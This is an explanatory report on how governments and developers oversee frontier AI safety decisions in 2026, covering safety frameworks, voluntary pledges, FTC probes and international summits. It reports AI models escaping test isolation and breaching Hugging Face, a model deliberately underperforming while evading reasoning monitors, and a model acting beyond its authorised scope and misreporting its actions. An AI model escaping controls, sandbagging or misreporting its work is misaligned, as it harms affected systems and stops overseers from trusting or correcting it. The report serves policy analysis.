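# Government oversight of frontier AI safety decisions: who measures the risk, who inspects the models, and what follows a failed evaluation

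## Who decides today whether a frontier model is safe enough?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time, such as GPT-6 Astra, which the American company OpenAI released in September 2026. The company that trains such a model and decides whether to release it is called the developer. For the most part, the developer also decides whether the model is safe enough.

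Two kinds of test inform that decision. A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, such as carry out a cyberattack or help somebody make a weapon. A safeguard evaluation measures whether the protections around the model work, such as whether it refuses a dangerous request when a user tries to trick it, or whether monitoring catches it acting without permission. A threshold is a stated level of capability or risk at which specified safeguards, or a halt, are required. A safety framework is the document in which a developer publishes its thresholds, tests and responses. Most of these frameworks are voluntary, although OpenAI also has a separate one that it wrote to meet Californian and European law.

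### From threshold to release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) shows the steps well because the company had to use it in public in 2026. OpenAI tracks dangers in three fields: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up AI research). It counts only severe harm, defined as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

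Each field has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at High significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, while a model at Critical opens a new route with no ready precedent. In cybersecurity, a model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on such targets from only a general goal.

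Before release, OpenAI staff run a set of automated tests. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score fixed in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a capability threshold. To learn what a determined attacker could get out of the model, they test a version that hardly ever refuses, with the best settings and tools available. Even so, OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. If doubt remains, it can order a deeper investigation by experts, laboratories or outside evaluators. OpenAI makes the final decision by "holistic judgment" on all the evidence, not by the scores alone.

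The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of OpenAI leaders. If the group finds that the model has crossed a threshold, it also needs a report on how harm could occur, the safeguards against each route to harm, how well they work, and the remaining risk. The group then judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI doesn't define that phrase with an overall number; staff choose a measure and a passing score for each safeguard. The group can recommend release, ask for more tests, or propose stronger safeguards or tighter limits on access. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. A model at the Critical level also needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI says it will halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

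Everyone in this chain works for OpenAI or sits on its board. Outside evaluators take part if OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and they are available. The company may also relax its requirements when a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar safeguards, provided it says so publicly and remains more protective than the rival. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) bases the conclusion in its title on an analysis of the policy's text. OpenAI could still do more than the text requires, and the Astra case is some evidence on whether it does.

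### Three decisions and three kinds of failure

Governments want a say in three parts of this procedure. The first is deciding which dangers count, where the threshold lies and which tests show that a model has crossed it. The second is deciding who may inspect the model and records and question the staff. The third is deciding what follows a bad result, which could be anything from a repeat test to an order to withdraw the model. OpenAI settles all three itself under its own framework. A government can gain a say in one part without the others. For example, a state institute may test a model by invitation but have no power to delay it, and a law may require a developer to publish thresholds but let it choose their level.

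The phrase "failed evaluation" covers events that call for different responses. If a model shows a dangerous capability for which adequate safeguards do not yet exist, the obvious response is to delay its release or restrict who can use it. If safeguards exist but fail under testing, the developer has to repair them and test again. The developer may also break its own procedure by skipping a test or ignoring a threshold. That is a fault in the company, whatever the model can do, and it casts doubt on the company's other reported results.

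A high score on a capability evaluation does not by itself block a model's release. A developer can still sell a model that crosses the most serious threshold in its own framework if it judges the safeguards sufficient, as OpenAI did with Astra.

### The breach at Hugging Face

The Astra decision came just after an accident. In July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an AI agent (a model that carries out long tasks with software tools) had compromised its infrastructure. The following week OpenAI announced that its own models had carried out the intrusion, including GPT-5.6 Sol, then its leading model, and a more capable unreleased model. OpenAI explained in a fuller account in August, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), that the models had bypassed the controls isolating them from the internet during internal cybersecurity evaluations.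 They had also compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. OpenAI admitted that nobody had been monitoring the model that escaped, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

Anthropic, Meta and Google also disclosed similar events in their own testing in 2026. These incidents raise doubts about relying mainly on checks before release. OpenAI attributed the Hugging Face breach chiefly to a research model that no customer could use. The models were running with reduced refusals, which make a capability evaluation more informative but also made this one dangerous. OpenAI later reported that, in retrospective tests, the safeguards on its commercial products would have prevented the breach. If so, the problem was how the company ran its own tests, which an inspector who sees only the finished product would miss. Hugging Face, the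 victim, told the public about the breach before OpenAI did.

### GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model still in development that had played no part in the breach. It had reached this view the night before, based on a few days of internal evaluations and expert assessments, and it published no scores. OpenAI paused internal activities with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, but did not halt development altogether. It also extended monitoring to every use of the model as an agent, including in training, and promised to work with government agencies and selected safety organisations on testing.

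More pauses came to light on 18 August. OpenAI had stopped some reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts) for two weeks and was keeping its largest planned run on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the pauses to the breach and the preliminary evidence about Astra. The company also said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, The Next Web reported. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026) says that OpenAI had just dissolved its Preparedness team, which watched for catastrophic risks, and given the team's duties to other groups. This report is less certain because it comes from an AI-generated summary. If it is accurate, responsibility for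 measuring risk changed hands while the decision on Astra was still open.

On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI declared its safeguards sufficient to release Astra, the first model it had placed at Critical. It also disclosed that it had restarted the large training run four days earlier.

The published evidence for the Critical rating is fairly detailed. Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, a public test of whether a model can exploit known software flaws, but OpenAI suspected that some of the flaws were in the model's training data. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra far outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on this test and exploited two previously unknown flaws. OpenAI's experts also had Astra attack widely used, well-defended software without hints. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied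 the release, Astra broke into a browser after 29 hours, though in a version that lacked some of the normal protections, and needed another 12 hours to defeat the official version. Astra took at most 12 hours to gain full control of an operating system from an ordinary user's account.

The outside evidence was more mixed. Irregular, a security company that tested Astra before release, reported that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real products, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. Because the Critical definition depends on attacks against hardened systems, Irregular's results alone would have made a weak case for the rating. OpenAI relied on its in-house work to justify the rating and took the more cautious reading. Outsiders cannot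 check that work, because OpenAI withheld the names of the products and the details of the attacks to protect systems that may still have the flaws. That seems a good reason, but it means the most important finding rests mainly on the developer's word.

OpenAI reported that, in testing, Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving disallowed cyber assistance, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation modelled on the July breach, GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards tried to attack the surrounding infrastructure in 56% of tests, and Astra never did.

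OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one experiment, researchers told each model to do badly on purpose in a test of dangerous knowledge and hide it. Software that reads a model's written reasoning caught GPT-5.6 Sol nearly every time, but caught Astra less than 11% of the time. OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable to catch such behaviour reliably if Astra attempted it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, also found abilities that could help Astra evade monitoring. In most of these tests somebody had instructed the model to deceive, and OpenAI's other evaluations found Astra less likely than its predecessor to break restrictions. Deliberate underperformance cannot have hidden the Critical cyber capability, which OpenAI had already found, but it is more of a worry in the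 other two fields, where OpenAI relied on lower scores to place Astra at High for biology and chemistry and below High for self-improvement.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September with its strongest cyber functions restricted. A small group of testers got them first, with wider access to follow through Daybreak Blue, a programme for defensive security work. In OpenAI's tests, the ordinary version completed 2.4% of requests to write a demonstration exploit, while the Daybreak Blue version completed 92%. OpenAI warned that the safeguards might interrupt ordinary users' legitimate work, including work unrelated to security, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported. In November, OpenAI offered GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model that it also rated Critical, only to vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity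 rating*.

OpenAI's leadership decided to release Astra on the recommendation of the Safety Advisory Group, using an internal report on the safeguards that the public can read only in summary. In 2025 OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. *Path to Astra* applied the 2025 definition of Critical and cited neither a new edition of the framework nor a published Critical standard for safeguards. This is not clearly a breach of OpenAI's own procedure, because "expect" is a weak word and the rule on halting development requires OpenAI only to have specified the safeguards, not to have published them. Outsiders cannot tell whether it had specified them in time.

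### GPT-6.1 Astra

The next decision, which OpenAI announced on 28 September, was not to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told *The Wall Street Journal* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users what it had done. It sometimes carried on without asking permission and misreported its own actions. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, Jain also said that the model was less inclined to give up on difficult tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised behaviour.

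This fits better as a failure of safeguards, because OpenAI had counted the first Astra's good behaviour among the protections that made its cyber skills acceptable. None of it is a dangerous capability in one of the framework's three fields. Jain, as quoted, spoke of a bar and did not mention a threshold in the framework.

The announcement followed two incidents involving other OpenAI models. One model had accessed an Australian health database, as The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* noted. On 20 September, a research model got round its network restrictions during training and reached a public chatbot. Mint reported that monitoring flagged the problem after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. The company then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models. The suspension lasted 11 days, according to *OpenAI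 自曝模型失控险情*, a summary of OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* by the Chinese news site IT之家. The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber* reported that training resumed in October with stronger protections and with the models cut off from the internet. Despite the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI released another model of the same generation on 29 September, the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol, which it advertised as close to Astra in intelligence.

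The public knows much less about why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra than about why it released GPT-6 Astra. The model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which the *Journal* did not name, according to The Free Press Journal. OpenAI's framework commits it to publish results for major deployments, which do not include models kept inside the company. A government could learn a good deal about where a developer draws the line from the models that fell short of it, but it depends on what the developer chooses to disclose about them. In November OpenAI began a pilot that may make the process somewhat more open. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, that will assess its models and safeguards from inside the company, under protocols covering scope, disputes and publication.

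## What have developers promised, and can they be held to it?

OpenAI wrote the Preparedness Framework on its own initiative and can rewrite it. OpenAI and its rivals have also made promises with governments present, most notably in 2023, 2024 and 2026. All of these promises are voluntary, and they differ in what developers agreed to do about measurement, outside inspection and bad evaluation results.

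### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to the eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024.

In the commitment most relevant to this report, the companies agreed to have their own staff and independent experts red-team their models, which means attacking them or trying to draw out dangerous behaviour. The testers would check whether a model could help with biological, chemical or radiological weapons, hack, or replicate itself, and whether it posed societal risks such as bias. The companies would also publish a report on each significant new release, including their safety evaluations, but could leave out details of dangerous capabilities if disclosing them would be irresponsible. They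 also agreed to share information about dangers with governments and to protect their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run).

The companies listed subjects to test but set no thresholds, so no result counted as a failure. Each company chose its own outside experts, and no government body gained a right to test anything. The text did not require a company to delay a release if it found something alarming, and companies faced no penalty for ignoring the whole list.

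The July commitments were also narrow in scope. They applied only to models more powerful overall than the industry's current best, then GPT-4, Claude 2 and their peers. Read literally, they exempted every new model from a company that stayed behind the leaders. The September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), applied to any model more powerful than the signatory's own best.

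The Biden administration called the commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations. The companies intended to keep them until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. In *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), the law firm DWT predicted that the commitments would provide "some measure of accountability" in the meantime.

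### Did the companies keep their word?

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 signatories on them. A company earned a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator required. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

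The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple scored lowest at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier safety, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%.

The leading companies had respectable totals, but results were weaker on the points that matter most for oversight. Every company described what its model could do, which also helps to market it, but even OpenAI got no point for reporting its model's limitations. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming had covered all the listed risks. They were also the only companies to show that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute, then the federal testing body, assess their models directly.

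Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, with 11 of the 16 scoring zero. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The lower figure must be right, because with 11 companies at zero and none of the other five above 66.7%, the average cannot exceed 20.8%.

A low score does not prove that a company broke its word, because the researchers counted only published evidence and most of the commitments did not require publication. Companies also have good reasons to keep some security arrangements secret. The researchers gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other behaviour conflicted with them, so a high score does not prove good conduct. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual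 exploitation.

Wang and colleagues reviewed hundreds of documents nearly a year and a half after the first companies signed, but for many of the promises, they could not determine whether the companies had kept them. They blame the design of the commitments, which were vague and came with no mechanism for monitoring. They recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show completion, and that companies publish a progress report, for instance six months after signing.

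A promise is easier to check when it commits a developer to give something specific to a particular recipient. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, four developers agreed to open their models to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not given the UK's AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) the agreed access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

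### The Seoul commitments of 2024

Developers made their next, more demanding promise at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, when 16 companies agreed to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They included most of the leading American developers, Mistral AI of France, Samsung and Naver of South Korea, and Zhipu of China.

Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The company would use the framework to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and to explain how it planned to keep risks below them and what it would do if a model reached one. If no safeguards could keep the risks below the thresholds, the company promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

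This went well beyond the 2023 commitments by linking a bad result to a consequence and by covering development as well as release. But the developer controls every step. It sets its own thresholds, with input from its home government only "as appropriate", and judges whether the remaining risk would stay below them. It should consider the results of outside evaluations, again "as appropriate", and must explain "how, if at all" governments and other outsiders take part in assessing its models. A company could set a threshold so high that no model would plausibly reach it and still claim to have kept its promise.

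The signatories also stated that their approaches to all eight paragraphs of the text, including the one with the promise to halt, "may evolve in the future", provided that they explain the changes in public.

The Seoul commitments may have encouraged companies to publish frameworks, but it is hard to say how much. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025), prepared for the Paris summit, reports progress on the company's promises and points to its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI first published that framework in December 2023, five months before Seoul, and Anthropic's is older still. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, counts 12 companies with such frameworks by early 2026. Legislators in California, New York and the European Union have since drawn on these frameworks.

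### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy's if-then commitments required Anthropic to adopt stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain dangerous capability. The company wrote that this "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" whenever its progress outran its safety procedures (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Anthropic dropped the promise to pause in version 3.0 of the policy, released on 24 February 2026.

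The promise had never been quite as firm as it sounded. Williams and Freund point out that the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival heading for imminent global catastrophe. The second version widened the exception, letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protections. These exceptions were easy to miss, and many people thought the promise was binding. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, acknowledged in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it had been easy to get this impression, though Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy.

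Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic committed to keep its existing protections against the misuse of its models for chemical and biological weapons. It moved stronger measures, such as security good enough to stop a state from stealing a model's weights, to its recommendations for the industry. It also promised to publish a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as public goals rather than "hard commitments". Every three to six months, it promised, it would publish a Risk Report that explains the overall danger from its models and its reasons for going ahead with them.

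Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change, including that the thresholds had turned out to be much more ambiguous than it expected. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to settle the question, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time the trial ended.

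Another reason was that one company could not meet the strictest requirements alone. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a research organisation, which found that the highest level of security for model weights was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. Anthropic had hoped that governments would act when models crossed the thresholds, but policymakers had turned towards competitiveness and economic growth instead.

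Anthropic also argued that if it slowed down by itself, less careful developers would take the lead. Williams and Freund explain that the old policy had given Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could bring expensive safeguards or even a pause. Any developer that interprets an ambiguous test and would be burdened by a bad result has a similar incentive to interpret the evidence in its own favor.

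Williams and Freund worried that the change made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have shown that the company took the danger seriously and might have prompted others to act. Reporting that the risk is too high and then justifying the release anyway would not have the same effect. They also argued that if competition is the real obstacle, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation that binds everyone. Under the new policy, the company still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, and it must get outside review of a Risk Report only in narrow circumstances. Other developers might copy the weaker commitments without copying the added transparency.

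On balance, though, Williams and Freund came to view the change more favourably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and thought it better for the company to be honest about that than to keep a promise it would not follow. Some readers were more critical. In a LessWrong forum discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter quoted an earlier description of such commitments, "if needed, we will delay AI deployment and/or development", and argued that it would be strange if this had meant "unless other groups are not also delaying".

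Anthropic's argument about competition is plausible, but if it is right, a promise to pause is least reliable when rivals are close behind, which is also when a government would most want to rely on it. The company restructured its policy before reaching the levels at which the old one would have become most burdensome, and no outsider had the power to object. It also seems to have stayed within the Seoul commitments, since it published its reasons. OpenAI's framework still contains its own exception for cases where rivals are less careful.

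### The White House Accord of 2026

On 29 September 2026, the day after OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned, President Donald Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a new set of promises. They are titled the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI in general. Microsoft, which had signed the earlier promises in 2023 and at Seoul, did not sign these, although its chief executive attended the event, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

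The companies agreed to four layers of "controls and audits", which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and after release. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should ensure that models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
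2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The Accord improves on the 2023 commitments in two ways. It covers training, so it would apply to a breach during a company's internal work, like the one at Hugging Face. It also calls for an outside check on whether the company's controls work, a separate task from looking for dangerous behaviour in a model.

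In other respects the companies promised less than before. The Accord contains no thresholds and no promise to halt, although five of the six companies (all but Nvidia) had accepted both at Seoul. Its four layers also omit the public report that the 2023 commitments included, so an auditor could tell a company's board that its monitoring had failed and the public might never hear of it.

The Accord also lets each company choose its auditor. It does not create a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so auditors could hold companies to different standards. The signatories plan to meet regularly to agree on standards and best practices. In an article carried by Hong Kong's The Standard, Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, told Reuters that he welcomed the idea of independent auditors but wanted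 them to report to an independent federal agency.

The same article reports that the Accord states no consequences for companies that do not comply. Trump called it "morally binding". The signatories acknowledged that, as the technology develops, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a conservative think tank, saw a shift towards admitting that the safety concerns are serious. Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations saw an attempt to look responsive without giving up the administration's view that regulation impedes innovation.

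The Accord had no timetable until 3 December, when members of the administration's AI task force met the signatories. According to the White House statement quoted in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), a Reuters report carried by CNA and The Standard, the companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would form the internal team, hire the external auditor, and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place. They are to have minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim to" have the board committee meet by that date to review compliance with the Accord.

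These dates make the Accord easier to check than the 2023 commitments, because outsiders can at least ask whether a company has hired an auditor. The dates are much less help in judging whether the audit is any good. The auditors may start work a month before there are minimum standards to audit against, and a committee of the company's own board will review compliance in January.

### Broken promises and the Federal Trade Commission

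None of these documents creates a penalty, but a US company that breaks a public promise may also break the law. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the act, treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something material, meaning likely to affect the consumer's choices. A case against a developer that advertised a safeguard it did not run would be fairly simple.

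The FTC usually settles such cases with a consent order. The company agrees to stop the deception, often has to submit to outside assessments, and typically stays under the order for 20 years. FTC investigations can lead to civil penalties (The Pulse of NH, *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026), but the commission generally cannot impose a fine the first time a company makes an ordinary deceptive claim. It can seek one if the company later violates the order. The Supreme Court's 2021 ruling in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* also made it harder for the FTC to recover consumers' money.

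Enforcement through FTC orders can be slow. In 2012 Facebook accepted an order to settle charges that it had deceived users about their privacy, and in 2019 it paid a $5 billion penalty after the FTC alleged that it had violated the order. A similar order against an AI developer could still be valuable, because it could turn a voluntary audit into a legal duty.

The FTC would find it difficult to enforce the promises described above in this way. Phrases such as "as appropriate" and "will aim to" leave little that it could prove false. A company that openly withdraws a promise, as Anthropic did, has a good defence against the charge that it misled anyone afterwards. The FTC would also have to show that the promise mattered to consumers, and probably few people choose a chatbot because of its maker's policy on pausing training. The people at risk may not even be customers. Hugging Face, for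 example, suffered from OpenAI's tests, not from a product it had bought.

The FTC can also act against "unfair" practices, even when a company has made no promise. It must then show that the practice caused consumers substantial injury that they could not reasonably avoid and that was not outweighed by benefits. This power could cover some careless testing, but it is poorly suited to a dangerous model that has not yet hurt anyone. Because deception law punishes companies for breaking promises but not for declining to make them, strict enforcement could also encourage developers to promise less.

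David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump on AI, argued that securities law and other legal authorities would penalise companies that ignore problems that their controls or auditors find. AI safety advocates told Reuters that such laws deal with harm only after it happens, The Standard reported.

On 30 September, the day after the companies signed the Accord, the FTC confirmed an investigation that had reportedly been under way for months, according to Keith's *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (2026). Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) reported that the investigation covers the whole industry, including METR, an independent research group that Anthropic and OpenAI had used to analyse incidents with their agents.

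On 14 October, the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands that each ran to more than 50 pages, as Curi (2026) first reported in *Scoop*. The commission asked for marketing materials as well as documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. The request for marketing materials suggests that the commission may compare what the companies told customers with what happened, although it has not announced a legal theory. Around the same time, eight states sued OpenAI under consumer protection law, claiming that ChatGPT harms minors.

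On 26 October, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The same day, Anthropic published its application to sell shares to the public and warned investors that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to its models' design. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had said in September that companies must answer for the harm their chatbots cause, and that logs showed the systems were following instructions rather than acting on their own. If the FTC adopts that view, developers will find it harder to blame an incident on a model's unexpected behaviour.

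By early November, the FTC had taken no formal action against either company, Infobae reported. But the investigation lets the government demand a developer's records and question its staff without the developer's consent, which none of the voluntary commitments allows.

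## What have governments asked for together?

American companies train most frontier models, but people use them worldwide, and a model that escapes a test can break into computers anywhere. Most governments have no authority over the people who decide whether these models are safe. Since 2023, they have tried to influence those decisions through joint statements that aren't legally binding. Governments have gradually asked for more outside testing but agreed on very little about what should follow a bad result.

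### Four summits, 2023 to 2026

Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. The declaration warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and gives frontier developers a "particularly strong responsibility" for ensuring safety, including through testing. It also includes plans to build governments' ability to evaluate models. But it leaves developers in charge of measuring the risk, gives nobody a right to inspect models, and doesn't specify any response to a failed evaluation.

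A smaller group of governments, without China, went further in a statement on safety testing at the same summit. They agreed with leading developers that governments should help test the next generation of models before and after release, particularly for dangers to national security. Testing still depended on developers' cooperation, which several were slow to provide.

In May 2024, the leaders of ten countries and the EU adopted the Seoul Declaration, which supported cooperation between state testing institutes. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU issued the Seoul Ministerial Statement, which China did not sign. They planned to work with developers and others to identify the thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without adequate safeguards. Their examples included a model that could meaningfully help a non-state group obtain chemical or biological weapons,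 and one that could evade human oversight through deception or by copying itself without permission. They intended to develop proposals before the next summit, in Paris. The ministers did not claim a right to inspect models or agree on what they would do if a model crossed a threshold.

The Paris summit of February 2025 produced no shared thresholds. About 60 signatories, including China, France and India, issued a statement mainly about making AI inclusive and sustainable. It only mentioned the companies' earlier voluntary commitments. The US and the UK refused to sign. The British government wanted more clarity on global governance and more attention to national security, while US Vice-President JD Vance warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill a growing industry.

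The US, the UK, China and more than 80 other countries and organisations endorsed the declaration from the New Delhi summit in February 2026. The declaration concentrated on spreading the benefits of AI and, on security, favoured voluntary measures led by industry. It contained no thresholds, inspection rights or consequences, so governments that disagreed about oversight had little reason to refuse.

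### The September call for mandatory testing

The breach at Hugging Face and similar incidents made some governments more demanding. On 21 September 2026, leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission issued a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which appears in full on the Finnish president's website. The countries included Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. The signatories noted that AI systems had recently got round testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems.

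They asked companies to develop safety protocols "including mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", and to give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification, and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

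These requests go well beyond what the four summits produced on measurement and inspection. The word "mandatory" is ambiguous, though, because the signatories addressed that request to companies, and a company can make testing mandatory in its own protocol while still controlling the test. The signatories did not promise to legislate or say who would choose the evaluators. They proposed that states meet if a model crosses a threshold. A meeting might lead to action but would not itself stop the model.

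According to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026), the US, China, the UK, France, Japan and India had not signed the appeal by 22 September. It therefore lacked the support of the US and China, where most of the leading developers are based.

### The United Nations and the US-China channel

The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the UN Security Council at a meeting on AI on 23 September, the Associated Press reported. The briefing imposed no obligations. The Council can bind UN members through a formal decision, but the US and China can each veto one. In the UN General Assembly, member states agreed in 2025 to create a scientific panel on AI and an annual dialogue on AI governance. The panel's 40 experts assess published research and have no power to inspect developers. Even so, the US voted against their appointment in February 2026.

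The US and China made a more specific arrangement that week, at a summit between Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping in Washington. They "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI [super intelligence] incidents", according to the White House fact sheet quoted in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026). They also set up a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. China's Foreign Ministry confirmed the plans in a one-page statement with few details, according to the Associated Press report *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (ABC News, 2026).

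The channel is meant to keep an incident or a misunderstanding from growing into a national security crisis. For example, an AI agent that escaped from an American company's test and broke into Chinese computers could look like an attack by the US government. A quick warning might prevent retaliation. But the agreement to set it up does not define an incident, set a deadline for reporting one, or require either side to disclose test results. It also requires nothing of developers, so a government might not know about an incident to report if the company responsible did not disclose it.

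This limited channel was still not operational in mid-November, and the two governments were relying largely on direct contact between senior officials, according to Reuters' sources cited in VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two sides would use talks in Shenzhen, China, to work out how to warn each other and to share ways of testing advanced systems.

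After Trump and Xi met there, Bessent announced a different agreement. Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, published in The Straits Times, reports him saying that both leaders wanted humans involved in any major military action. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the governments did not include this understanding in any written statement. The agreement concerns how armed forces use AI and would not help either government find out whether a developer's safeguards work.

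### The Paris Declaration of November 2026

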